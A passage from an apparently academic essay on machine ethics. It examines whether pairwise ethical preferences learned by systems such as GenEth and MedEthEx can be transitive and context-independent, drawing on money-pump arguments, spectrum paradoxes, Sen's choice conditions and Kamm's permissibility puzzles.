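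Qin and colleagues use these results in three ways. They compare every pair and count wins, run an ordinary sort, or make a few passes from bottom to top through an existing list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. One pass finds the best passage if the model's preferences and ties are transitive.

If ties aren't transitive, the pass can fail. Suppose the three actions from the earlier readiness example are listed 0, 1, 2 from top to bottom. The pass compares 2 with 1 and finds a tie, then compares 1 with 0 and finds another. If ties leave the order unchanged, the worst action, 0, stays on top. This is a realistic danger with language models, because treating every disagreement between the two presentation orders as a tie can produce many ties. The single pass described earlier avoids this mistake.

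Later work on sorting with language models acknowledges intransitivity but hasn't solved it. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) points out that finding the most likely ranking becomes an ordinary sorting problem only if the model's preferences are transitive, and calls transitivity a strong assumption. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) tries to make sorting more efficient by batching comparisons and reusing stored answers. It warns that models can be inconsistent about documents of nearly equal relevance, and leaves open whether methods that don't assume transitivity would work better in practice.

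The main reason to skip comparisons is the number of language model calls, since comparing every pair of 100 passages in both orders takes 9,900. Comparing six actions this way takes 30 calls, which don't depend on one another, so a robot can make them all at once and check for cycles before it acts.

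## Whether "ethically better than" must be transitive

A cycle in a robot's learned preferences could mean that the learned rule is wrong, in which case the designers should correct it. But the rule could also be right, because "ethically better than" might itself be cyclic among those actions. Removing the cycle would then make the robot's ethics less accurate. Moral philosophers dispute whether betterness must be transitive, and experiments on people's choices can't settle the question, since people can be consistently mistaken.

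### What "better" means

The shortest argument for transitivity is about language. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, considers it a fact of logic that betterness is transitive, because he thinks all comparatives are transitive, "better than" as much as "taller than". "Beats" in rock, paper, scissors is not transitive, but this is no counterexample, because "beats" isn't the comparative of a property.

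The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that being better means having a higher degree of goodness, and that a thing's degree of goodness doesn't depend on what it is compared with. Because degrees are ordered, he concludes that "better than" is transitive.

Larry Temkin, the best-known critic of transitivity, grants that "better than" may be transitive by definition in one sense. But he thinks that in another sense, where y is better than x if one has most reason to prefer y to x, it expresses an important relation that need not be transitive. Nebel (2018) describes this reply in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* but defends transitivity himself.

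This reply limits how far Broome's argument can show that a machine's ethical preferences must be transitive. If "better" is transitive by definition, ethicists who give cyclic verdicts are not reporting what is better, but they could still be correctly reporting what one has most reason to do. The question in GenEth is which of two actions is ethically preferable, which is closer to Temkin's sense of "better" than to Broome's point about grammar.

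### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they let other people take your money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, begins with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gains prestige for slightly less pay. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean charges $20 for each swap:

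1. He pays $20 to exchange A for C.
2. He pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. He pays $20 to exchange B for A.

He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

If the academic knows all three offers in advance, however, he can avoid this. He can predict that if he accepts the second swap, he will also accept the third and end up back with A, $60 poorer. He would rather keep C, so he stops after the first swap. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to his original one, which isn't exploitation.

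Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, which works on people who plan ahead. Applied to the contracts, it goes like this. The dean first offers to let the academic keep A and leave for $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer to exchange A for B at no charge. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer to exchange A for C, also at no charge. The academic reasons backwards:

1. At the last offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A.
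2. The second offer is therefore really a choice between B and C, and he would take B.
3. The first offer is therefore really a choice between B and A minus $20. His preference for A over B is worth more than $20 to him, so he pays.

He has paid for a contract that he could have kept by refusing everything.

An agent with cyclic preferences might resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that the agent would still prefer C to A at the last offer, and that having made a plan gives him no reason to act against that preference. The agent could avoid exploitation by changing his preferences so that he no longer wants C, but then they would no longer be cyclic. He might also dislike being exploited for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because it means caring about an opportunity that is already lost. Some critics of money pumps think Gustafsson dismisses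 these responses too quickly, and that a rational person can stick to a plan.

Another objection is that such arguments prove too much, because an endless series of offers could seem to exploit even someone with transitive preferences. Suppose each offer adds a little money, but anyone who accepts all of them must return the money and pay a penalty. Gustafsson answers that someone who plans ahead can't rationally accept every offer, since they would foresee the penalty at the first one.

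It also doesn't matter to Gustafsson that few people will ever meet such a dean. He aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and thinks this shouldn't depend on which offers a person happens to receive. The practical danger is greater for a robot than for the academic. The eldercare robot compares its current actions without predicting its later choices, so even the simple pump could work on it. With a cyclic principle, it could use some battery charge on each switch and end up back at the action it started with.

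The money-pump argument is about preferences, so it applies to betterness only if we also assume that a rational person can always prefer what is better. Someone who thinks betterness is cyclic could deny this assumption, or accept that a good person is sometimes exploitable. The argument therefore makes cyclic betterness harder to defend but doesn't refute it.

### Combining outcomes

Huemer has another argument that needs no trades. Suppose x is better than y, y is better than z, and z is better than x. Imagine two distant planets that have no effect on each other, and compare these combinations:

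| Combination | First planet | Second planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y |
| 2 | y | z |
| 3 | y | x |

Combination 1 is better than combination 2 on both planets, so it is better overall. Combination 2 matches combination 3 on the first planet and is better on the second, so it is better overall than combination 3. But combinations 1 and 3 differ only in which planet has x and which has y, and that shouldn't matter. So combinations 1 and 2 are each better than the other.

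No one wants to accept that result. Even Temkin, who is open to rejecting transitivity, insists that if one thing is better than another, the second isn't better than the first. So he would have to deny that improving each of two unrelated parts always improves the whole. That principle is hard to doubt when the parts really are unrelated. The argument also doesn't depend on any assumptions about language or how people trade.

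### From a year of agony to 33 million years of mild pain

The main argument against transitivity comes from Stuart Rachels and Temkin. It uses a long series of painful experiences, and Nebel gives a version due to Rachels. At each step the pain becomes slightly less intense but lasts twice as long:

| Experience | Duration | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | excruciating agony |
| B | 2 years | slightly less intense than A |
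| C | 4 years | slightly less intense than B |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 16,777,216 years | mild |
| Z | 33,554,432 years | slightly milder, like a hangnail |

The lives that contain these experiences are equally long and otherwise neutral. To many people, A seems better than B, because a slight reduction in the intensity of the agony doesn't make up for doubling its length. For the same reason B seems better than C, and so on down to Z. But Z also seems better than A, since no amount of mild discomfort seems as bad as a year of torture. If all 26 judgements are right, "better than" can form a cycle.

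GenEth could learn this circle from two cases. Suppose that each doubling of the duration lowers an action's score on the duration duty by one degree, and each step up in intensity lowers its score on the intensity duty by one degree. The differentials on duration and intensity are then (1, −1) for A over B and (−25, 25) for Z over A. These verdicts are consistent, and a principle with two clauses fits them: duration ≥ 1 and intensity ≥ −1, or intensity ≥ 25. Since every neighbouring pair has the same differentials as A and B, one training case is enough to settle all 25 steps.

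Temkin explains the circle by arguing that different factors matter in different comparisons. A and B are similar kinds of pain, so duration matters a lot when comparing them. A and Z are so different in kind that duration hardly matters. On this view, nothing about A alone determines how it compares with everything else. Huemer denies this. The Andersons' clauses already work this way. In the eldercare principle, when one action leads by two degrees on mobility, harm and autonomy are irrelevant, though both matter in closer comparisons.

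Temkin applies the same idea to Derek Parfit's puzzle about population, which Dancy discusses in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*. The puzzle starts with a group of people who have excellent lives, then adds others whose lives are worth living but less good. The resulting inequality doesn't seem to make things worse, because it arises only from adding people. But it does seem to count against the enlarged group when we compare that group with one of the same size in which everyone has an equally good life, so a factor that is irrelevant in one comparison can matter in another.

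Temkin argues that people must give up either transitivity or some moral judgements they find compelling, and that both choices have serious drawbacks. He doesn't conclude that transitivity is false.

### Which comparison to give up

Defenders of transitivity must reject at least one of the 26 judgements. Some reject the last and accept that 33 million years of mild pain would be worse than a year of agony. They argue that intuition is unreliable here because nobody can imagine a period of about 400,000 human lifetimes.

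Shortening the durations in the series gives this reply some support. If A lasts one minute instead of one year, Z lasts about 64 years, which a person can roughly imagine. It is then much less obvious that Z is better than A, and many people might choose the minute of agony. Temkin's supporters can answer that their judgement never depended on imagining the total, because they think mild pain is too different in kind from torture to add up to it.

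Others reject one of the small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports a definition on which two things are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Two neighbouring experiences somewhere in the series might be incommensurable, which would break the chain of comparisons. The chain would also break if "better" is vague, so that for some neighbours there is no definite answer about which is better.

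Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, agree that these replies work formally but find a hidden drawback. In the usual argument, the first experience is radically worse than the last, so the replies need what they call radical incommensurability or vagueness between some neighbours. A supporter of the argument can lengthen the milder pain at any step. If two pains differ only slightly in intensity, one would expect a thousandfold increase in duration to make the milder one definitely worse. To block the argument, there must be a step where even that increase doesn't make the milder pain definitely worse.

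Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop a related reply for population ethics, in which some members of a series are only "almost better" than their neighbours. Being almost better isn't transitive, so each comparison between neighbours can seem right without the comparisons forming a cycle.

None of these replies can be built into a learned principle that uses only differentials if the scores are evenly spaced, because the principle must then give the same result for all 25 steps. The ethicist would have to score intensity unevenly, so that the step where the comparison fails differs from the others. Raising the score for a fully autonomous refusal removed MedEthEx's cycle in the same way.

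### Nebel's combined series

Nebel's argument puts pressure on anyone who accepts the cycle. He combines pleasure and pain in one series:

- **A** has about 101 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony.
- **B** has half as many years of slightly greater pleasure, and two years of slightly milder pain.
- The series continues in this way to **Z**, which has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

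The reasoning behind the first series implies that each of these is worse than the one before, because the pleasure lasts half as long and the pain twice as long. Yet Z seems better than A, because it replaces agony with mild pain and mild pleasure with ecstasy. Someone who reasons this way should also think that A is bad overall and Z is good.

Nebel then adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. A is bad and B is worse, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad too. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that Z is bad, although Z seemed good. The argument does not require betterness to be transitive. Those who accept the cycle must therefore say either that something good can be worse than something bad, or that nothing is good or bad.

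Temkin answers by imagining a series of heads, each with many more hairs than the last but a slightly less even covering. Each seems hairier than the one before, but the final head has a large bald spot and isn't hairy. Temkin concludes that the standard for being hairy differs from the standard for being hairier. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because if the number of hairs makes a head hairier, it should also help make it hairy. He adds that if you want one thing and prefer a second to it, you must also want the second.

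This is the best reply to Rachels and Temkin, because it rests on a principle that is harder to reject than transitivity. It also counts against the appeal to incommensurability. If two things are comparable and only one is bad, the bad one is surely worse. So if A is bad, and B is either worse than A or incommensurable with it but still comparable, B must be bad too, and the argument continues to Z as before.

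Nebel tentatively concludes that the series resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Similarly, a small change in intensity never seems to outweigh a large change in duration, but the small changes add up. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, agrees that at least some of these arguments arise from vagueness, though they differ in form from the heap paradox.

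### One death and 300 million headaches

Similar cycles appear when harms fall on different people. Many people accept limited aggregation, the view that many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one, but only if they are serious enough by comparison. Suppose you can protect only one of several groups, and consider these premises:

1. Preventing 50 people from each losing a limb is better than preventing one death.
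2. Preventing a somewhat less serious harm to 50 times as many people is better at each further step. So 2,500 lost fingers outrank 50 lost limbs, 125,000 broken arms outrank the fingers, 6.25 million cases of flu outrank the broken arms, and 312.5 million headaches outrank the flu.
3. Preventing one death is better than preventing any number of headaches.

The headaches outrank the flu, and the rankings continue through broken arms, fingers and limbs to the death. But the death outranks the headaches, so the six options form a cycle.

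Utilitarians who add up harms reject premise 3 and accept that enough headaches outweigh a life. People who give life absolute priority reject premise 1. Someone who appeals to vagueness would say that at least one step in premise 2 isn't definitely true. The philosopher John Taurek rejected premises 1 and 2 because he denied that harms to different people add up to anything worse, so he thought five people's headaches are no worse than one person's.

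Taurek's view has its own difficulty with transitivity. If you can save either one person or five others, he thinks neither choice is better. His view is the same if a sixth person joins the five, although saving all six is surely better than saving only five. If "neither is better" means "equally good", then saving five is as good as saving one, and saving one is as good as saving six, so by transitivity saving five is as good as saving six. His defenders can avoid this contradiction by saying that the choices are incommensurable instead of equal.

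Friedman (2009), in *Intransitive Ethics*, argues that the problem affects every ethical theory complex enough to be minimally plausible. He thinks act utilitarianism escapes it only in its least plausible version, and he calls the result a foundational crisis in ethics. He also denies that these arguments are merely versions of the heap paradox. It is persuasive that the problem extends so widely, since a utilitarian who adds up harms still has to decide how a year of agony compares with ages of mild pain. But the premises that generate a cycle may not all be true, however natural each one is.

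In a later paper, *Intransitivity and Priority Setting*, Friedman and Danis (2011) try to avoid the problem. Their proposal makes no judgements about adding up harms to different people, which they regard as the source of the most troubling intransitivity. A robot caring for one patient at home can often avoid such judgements too, but one that serves a whole facility, as in the Andersons' EthEl scenario, will sometimes have to weigh one resident's serious need against the smaller needs of several others.

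### Cycles among duties

Some proposed cycles do not need large numbers. In *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality*, Willenken (2012) argues that very plausible moral principles generate sets of actions in which one has stronger reason to do B than A, C than B, and A than C. He thinks almost anything recognisable as commonsense morality leads to such cycles.

Willenken argues against the idea that one can restate commonsense morality as a ranking of outcomes from the agent's point of view, together with an instruction to bring about the best one. If reasons are cyclic, no such ranking exists. The Andersons also try to turn commonsense duties into a ranked list, so their project would have the same problem. Willenken concludes that people must choose between commonsense morality and the view that a rational person's reasons can't be cyclic.

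Critics reply that the cycles depend on how one describes the actions. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012) argues that the cycles appear only under an unusual way of deciding what counts as the same action. Simkulet (2014), in *The Deontic Cycling Problem*, attributes them to incomplete descriptions of the cases. MedEthEx's cycle supports this kind of reply, because it depended on a description that omitted whether the patient's refusal was fully his own.

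The reply needs a limit, however. Gustafsson points out that anyone who can divide outcomes as finely as they like can remove every cycle by treating an action as different in each comparison. Transitivity would then rule out nothing. He proposes treating two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. GenEth needs a similar rule, because its users can always add a feature to remove a contradiction.

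### Better, and what one ought to do

Even if betterness is transitive, verdicts about what to do may not be. A case from the philosopher Frances Kamm shows why. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend, and on the way you pass a burning building where you could save a life at great risk to yourself. You may break the promise to attempt the rescue. You may also decline the rescue because of the risk. But you may not break the promise just to sit on a bench.

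Ranked by outcome, the rescue may be best, keeping the promise second and sitting on the bench last, which is a transitive ranking. But although sitting is a permissible alternative to the rescue, and the rescue to keeping the promise, sitting isn't a permissible alternative to keeping the promise. *Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem* examines whether such cases show that "is a permissible alternative to" isn't transitive.

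If a principle recorded these permissions as ties, an insertion sort could put sitting first, as it can with any intransitive ties. But Kamm's case depends on what a person may refuse to sacrifice, and a robot has no comparable claim to protect itself. Its battery matters mainly because a robot without power can't help anyone.

Tucker separates the two questions less sharply. *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality* argues that a permissible act is always better than an impermissible alternative, since otherwise moral rankings would conflict with judgments of right and wrong. On either view, designers should tell ethicists which question they are answering, because an ethicist might judge the rescue better than sitting and still say that either is allowed.

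### Parity

The philosopher Ruth Chang has proposed that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, explain it with her example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other. Yet they are comparable, because Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a very bad composer. They also aren't equally creative, because then a slightly more creative Michelangelo would be more creative than Mozart, and that doesn't seem right either.

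Parity isn't transitive. For example, Michelangelo is on a par with Mozart, and Mozart is on a par with a slightly improved Michelangelo, but the improved Michelangelo is better than the original. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that this creates a special problem for robots. Betterness and equality follow from the features of each item, but parity would have to appear in the training data as a fact about pairs, making the data far more complex.

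This worry is weaker for the Andersons' systems, which already learn from pairs. An ethicist could enter two actions that are on a par as a negative case in both directions, as *GENETH* does with equal actions in its simplest example. The principle would then rank neither above the other. The sort is the bigger danger, because it could rank the original Michelangelo above the improved one, just as it can misplace actions when ties aren't transitive.

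Switching between options on a par is also risky. Gustafsson describes a person who exchanges A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A, with no preference against either exchange. The person doesn't have to make both exchanges, so this exploits people less reliably than a cycle does. But a robot that picks again at every moment could make both by accident.

Chang thinks that people facing such choices can create a reason to choose one option by committing themselves to it. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that robots have no will or authority with which to do this. A designer could program the robot to choose P over R whenever they are on a par, but the robot would then face new hard cases, such as P against a slightly improved R. It could telephone its user for a decision, but this would make it less autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren also consider letting the robot pick any of the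 options, which seems reasonable if each is good enough. The robot must first recognise, however, that the options are on a par.

### Deciding whether a cycle is a mistake

*Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that moral intuition is too unreliable to reveal real cycles. If one person in a million mistakenly reports an alien spaceship, reports of a real spaceship seen by one in a billion would be indistinguishable from the errors. Moral judgements vary with the person, the culture and the wording of the question, so an occasional cycle in them is weak evidence that morality is cyclic.

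Many people make the same judgements about the pain series, so random error can't explain them, but a shared shortcut could. Tversky's participants neglected small differences in a gamble's chance of winning until those differences added up. People may neglect small differences in pain intensity in the same way, which would make each step seem clearer than it is.

Designers should therefore start by assuming that a cycle is a mistake. The cycles in MedEthEx and the eldercare principle come from extrapolation and scoring, and no ethicist has endorsed every verdict in them. The philosophical examples are more serious, but each depends on a disputed premise. To test the assumption, designers can show an ethicist the whole cycle and see whether she withdraws a verdict or points out a missing feature.

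If she stands by every verdict, the cycle may accurately reflect her moral views. Sorting the actions would still be the wrong way to act on those views, because any ordering would contradict at least one of her verdicts.

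## Whether verdicts on pairs settle a choice among three

Removing every cycle and intransitive tie from a principle would make its ranking well defined, but the ranking could still be wrong. The comparison function receives only the duty vectors of two actions, so its verdict on a and b stays the same whether or not c is available. An ethicist's verdict might change when c is added. This worry differs from Temkin's, who thinks that different factors matter when comparing different pairs, because here the pair stays the same and only the list of alternatives grows.

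### Sen's two conditions

Economists describe choices with a choice function, which takes a set of available options and returns the ones that the chooser hasn't ruled out. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, named two conditions on how its results for different sets should fit together:

- Alpha: an option chosen from a set is also chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The tallest person in a town is also the tallest person on her street.
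- Beta: if two options are both chosen from a set, adding more options can't leave one of them chosen and the other not. If two people are joint tallest on their street, and one of them is among the tallest in town, so is the other.

Choosing the top of a fixed total and transitive ranking always satisfies both:

1. For alpha, suppose x ranks at least as high as everything in the larger set. Then it ranks at least as high as everything in the smaller one.
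2. For beta, suppose x and y are both at the top of the smaller set, so they tie. If x is also at the top of the larger set, then y ranks at least as high as x, and x at least as high as everything else there. By transitivity, y is at the top too.

Only the second step needs transitivity. An action that is unbeaten in a set is also unbeaten in any subset that contains it, so choosing the unbeaten actions satisfies alpha under any fixed pairwise principle. Beta can fail if ties are intransitive. For example, two actions with readiness scores of 0 and 1 tie, so both are unbeaten. Adding an action that scores 2 eliminates the action that scores 0 but not the one that scores 1.

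Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, states the converse for a finite set of options. If someone's choices from every subset satisfy alpha and beta, a single total and transitive ranking explains them all. He also shows that choices from pairs alone can't test these conditions. Someone who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x satisfies both trivially, because no pair contains another pair and no two options are chosen together. Testing them also requires choices from sets of three, which for six actions means 20 more questions in each situation. GenEth records only pairs, so its training data can't violate either condition.

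### Saving one child when you could save two

Joe Horton published the all-or-nothing problem in 2017. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) discusses a version in which two children face a deadly threat. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one child, or sacrifice them to save both. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because you could save both with the same sacrifice.

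| Available actions | Permissible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, save one | both | neither |
| Do nothing, save both | both | neither |
| Save one, save both | save both | save one |
| All three | do nothing, save both | save one |

These verdicts violate beta. Doing nothing and saving one child are both permissible when they are the only options, but when you can also save both children, only doing nothing remains permissible of those two. No total and transitive ranking can produce this result. If "both permissible" means a tie, doing nothing ties with each of the rescues, so the two rescues would have to tie with each other.

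A fixed pairwise principle can still give the right permissions if the machine chooses from the unbeaten actions. Here those are saving both and doing nothing, since saving both beats saving one. Sorting is less reliable because, as in the readiness example, an insertion sort with the repaired comparison function can put the wrong action first. If the starting order is save one, do nothing, save both, the sort finds two ties and leaves saving one first, without comparing the two rescues.

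### A harm that becomes permissible because of a worse one

Kamm's problem of secondary permissibility is harder for pairwise rules. *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility* (Pummer, 2022) presents it with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five strangers. You may be able to save them by turning the trolley onto another person, which would kill him, or by hurling him at the trolley, which would paralyse him from the waist down.

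When there is only one way to save the five, most people think that turning is permissible and hurling is not. A common explanation is that turning harms the person as a side effect, while hurling harms him as a means of saving them. When both are possible, however, hurling seems permissible and turning seems wrong, because turning would harm the same person more for the same result.

| Available actions | Permissible | Wrong |
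|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, turn | both | neither |
| Do nothing, hurl | do nothing | hurl |
| Turn, hurl | hurl | turn |
| All three | do nothing, hurl | turn |

The third row is an inference from the lesser harm, and the table assumes that doing nothing is permissible whenever it is possible.

This time alpha fails, because hurling is permissible when all three actions are available but not when the only alternative is to do nothing. Choosing unbeaten actions always satisfies alpha, so it can't give these verdicts. Doing nothing beats hurling, and hurling beats turning, so doing nothing is the only unbeaten action, and the five die. Copeland's rule also selects doing nothing, which has one and a half wins, compared with one for hurling and half for turning.

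Suppose an ethicist thinks that turning is better than letting the five die, not merely permissible. She then ranks turning above doing nothing, doing nothing above hurling, and hurling above turning, so her pairwise verdicts form a cycle. A rule that treats the actions alike can't single out one action from a three-way cycle, so it can't permit hurling and forbid turning.

Kamm proposes that you may harm someone as a substitute for something worse that you could permissibly have done to him. On one reading, a lesser harm is permissible whenever the greater one would have been permissible if the lesser weren't an option. Pummer reports an objection to this reading by the philosopher Peter Graham. Suppose you can save the five by killing a person as a means or by paralysing him as a means, and he would consent to being killed only if there were no other way to save them. Killing him would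 be permissible if you couldn't paralyse him instead, but that doesn't make it permissible to paralyse him when you could do either.

Graham's better version uses two conditions. The harm must not be too large for the good it achieves, given whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and no permissible alternative may achieve the same good with less harm. Hurling fails the first condition, but this doesn't count against it if a more harmful way of saving the five meets that condition. Turning is more harmful and meets it, so hurling becomes permissible. Turning then fails the second condition, because hurling saves the five with less harm.

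Pummer offers another explanation. The victim might refuse to be harmed but add that, if you are going to harm him, he would rather be hurled. This "contrastive consent" removes only his complaint about being hurled instead of being killed by the trolley, so he still hasn't consented to being hurled. If he is indifferent between the two harms and refuses even contrastive consent, Graham's conditions still permit hurling him, but contrastive consent can no longer explain why.

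On both explanations, whether you may hurl him instead of doing nothing depends on a third action. If a learned principle compares only hurling with doing nothing, that third action cannot affect its verdict unless the duty values somehow record it.

### Describing the actions more finely

One reply is that the action has changed. "Saving one child when that is all you can do" differs from "saving one child and leaving another to die for no reason", and "hurling someone to spare him a worse harm" differs from simply hurling him. Described this way, the choices no longer violate alpha or beta, because the same action doesn't appear in both sets.

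The reply is natural in everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple, but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices violate alpha if the apple is described as "an apple" in both cases, but not if it is described as "the last piece of fruit" in the first. In another example, a visitor would stay for tea, but leaves when his friend offers a choice between tea and cocaine. The visitor learns something about his friend from the new option.

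Some philosophers dismiss such examples because Sen's conditions were meant to apply only when an added option gives the chooser no new information about the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* doubts that anyone can separate added options that give such information from those that don't without relying on conditions much like the ones in dispute. Moreover, in the all-or-nothing problem, the option of saving both children reveals nothing new about the first child or your arms.

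Finer descriptions of the options need the same limit here as they did with cycles, because without it any choices would satisfy alpha and beta. The description "saving one child when you could save two" seems to pass Gustafsson's test, since a rational person could care about the child left behind.

A system that learns from pairs has more to learn when the description of each action includes more of the set of alternatives. Each of the eldercare robot's six actions belongs to 31 sets that contain at least one other action. Describing each action by its full set of alternatives would therefore turn six actions into 186. The system could infer nothing about one set from a verdict learned in another, so the pairwise method would lose its main advantage.

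Adding one feature takes much less work. Suppose an ethicist tells GenEth that saving one is preferable to doing nothing, and later that doing nothing is preferable to saving one if saving both is also possible. GenEth would detect a contradiction and prompt for a new feature. The user could enter "gives up a better rescue that requires no greater sacrifice". The principle would still compare two actions at a time, but the software would first have to examine the whole set of actions to give each one its value on the corresponding duty.

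This works only if someone enters the second case. An ordinary GenEth dilemma has only two available actions, so nothing would prompt the ethicist to think of that case. She has to compare two actions while knowing about a third.

Defining the feature can also require moral judgement. In the original problem, a program could look for an alternative that is at least as good on every duty and better on one. But Pummer describes a version with six children in which the same sacrifice can save either one child or the other five. Saving the one still seems wrong, but this test would miss it because saving the five is worse for that one child. To detect it, the program would need a rule that five lives outweigh one, and the principle was supposed to provide that kind of comparison.

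### Permissible actions and better actions

Another reply is that permissibility is not a ranking. Saving both children could be better than saving one, and saving one better than doing nothing, even if only saving one is wrong. This ranking is total and transitive, and a robot that acted on it would save both children.

The order of the options below the top one matters more for an advisor like MedEthEx, because if a user is unwilling to follow the first recommendation, the second should be the next best choice. Horton points out that if saving neither child is permissible and saving only one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither rather than only one. Yet someone who is willing to save one child but not both surely shouldn't be discouraged on moral grounds from saving one.

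Pummer denies that whenever one action is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. He imagines two buttons that would each drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. The first would save a hundred children, and the second would save the same hundred and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Pressing neither button is permissible, and pressing the first seems wrong. By Horton's reasoning, if you aren't going to save the foot, you ought to let all hundred children die, which is absurd. Pummer concludes that if you aren't going to do the best action, you may do either the next best or nothing.

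Tucker draws the opposite conclusion about the ranking. He thinks saving one is better than doing nothing when those are the only options, but worse than doing nothing when you could also save both. To explain which actions are permissible, he gives each action a "justifying weight", which counts towards its being permissible, and a "requiring weight", which counts against its alternatives. An action is permissible if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of every alternative.

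| Action | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 | 0 |
| Save one | 100 | 100 |
| Save both | 200 | 200 |

Saving one is permissible if the only alternative is to do nothing, because 100 is more than 0. It becomes wrong when saving both is possible, because 100 is less than 200. Doing nothing is permissible in both cases. These checks are pairwise and the weights never change, so a machine could use them to find the permissible actions. But the ranking changes, because Tucker holds that a permissible action is always better than a wrong one. Doing nothing therefore moves above saving one when saving one becomes wrong.

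If Tucker is right, no fixed comparison function can rank the three actions correctly in both situations. Pummer's ranking is more plausible, because it is hard to believe that letting a hundred children die is better than saving them without also saving a foot. Tucker does accept that someone who won't save both children ought to save one, but only on a particular reading of "ought".

Even when permissibility is separated from ranking, the ranking of two actions may still depend on what other actions are available. Pummer considers a choice between doing nothing, sacrificing your arms to save one child's left arm, and making the same sacrifice to save that arm and another child's life. Saving only the arm is generous if the third option is unavailable, but if it is available, saving only the arm may be so disrespectful to the child left to die that it is worse than doing nothing.

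### Rejecting the verdicts

One can also deny that the verdicts are right. An act consequentialist, who judges each act by its outcome, denies that you may do nothing while two children die. Horton denies this too, but only for people willing to make the sacrifice. If you would give up your arms to save one child, you can't use losing them as an excuse for not saving both.

Horton recognises an awkward consequence of his solution. Anyone who makes a sacrifice to help others was willing to make it, so on his view it was never optional and did not go beyond the call of duty. Pummer adds that selfish people seem to have less demanding duties on this view. If two people both keep their arms, but only one was willing to lose them, Horton's view implies that only the willing one acts wrongly.

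*Against substitutive harm* argues that Kamm's principle of secondary permissibility is incorrect despite its appeal, and rejects the claim that the substitute leaves its victims no worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been. *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine* (2015) objects more narrowly to using the principle to defend the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm is harder to justify as a means than as a side effect.

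People who accept the original cases can still disagree about where they apply. Räsänen used the all-or-nothing problem to discuss reducing a twin pregnancy to a single one, and *Twin pregnancy reduction is not an 'all or nothing' problem* disputes the comparison.

These objections weaken the case against fixed pairwise rules, but a designer can't rely on them. An ethicist who trains a machine may well share the common intuitions, and GenEth can't detect this from choices between two actions.

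### "The other action" in MedEthEx

MedEthEx has a more basic problem, which doesn't depend on any disputed moral case. Anderson and colleagues define a positive beneficence score by how much the action would improve the patient's quality of life (1 for somewhat, 2 for significantly), but a negative score by how much "the other action" would have improved it.

The definition works well with two actions. In the case of the patient with a large facial growth, trying again to persuade him to have surgery scores 2, and accepting his refusal scores −2. A third option would be to accept his refusal and refer him to a make-up specialist who could partly conceal the growth. The referral scores 1 because it would improve his life somewhat. But it also scores −2 when compared with trying again, because "the other action" would then improve his life significantly.

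Switching from one of these scores to the other reverses the verdict. Suppose none of the actions affects harm, and the referral scores 1 on autonomy because it respects the patient's wishes as much as accepting does.

| Beneficence score for the referral | Trying again minus referral | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (its own benefit) | (0, 1, −2) | referral strictly preferred, through clause 2 |
| −2 (the other action's benefit) | (0, 4, −2) | trying again strictly preferred, through clause 4 |

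Trying again beats simply accepting, as it did in training. With the first score, the referral is therefore the only action that no other action beats, but with the second, trying again beats both alternatives. Both calculations use the same facts about the patient and the same learned clauses.

Accepting also has no fixed score, since it scores −2 compared with trying again but −1 compared with the referral. If a program recalculates the scores for each pair, differentials no longer add up along a chain of actions. Trying again leads accepting by 4, but it leads the referral by 1 or 4 and the referral leads accepting by 2, which adds up to 3 or 6. The earlier test for transitivity relies on differentials adding up, so even a principle that passed it could produce a cycle.

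The simplest fix is to measure benefit from a fixed starting point, such as the patient's present quality of life. Accepting then scores 0, the referral 1 and trying again 2, whatever other actions are available. This loses no information about forgone benefits, because the program compares actions by subtracting their scores. The original definition counts each benefit twice, as a gain for one action and as a loss for the other, which is why the surgery gives a lead of 4 instead of 2.

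MedEthEx would have to relearn its clauses on the new scale. The facial-growth case would become (0, 2, −2) and the swapped virus case (0, 1, −2), so a beneficence bound of 2 could still separate them. The harm scores would need a similar change, since −1 and −2 refer to harm that "could have been prevented", which depends on the available alternatives.

### An empty threat from the eldercare robot

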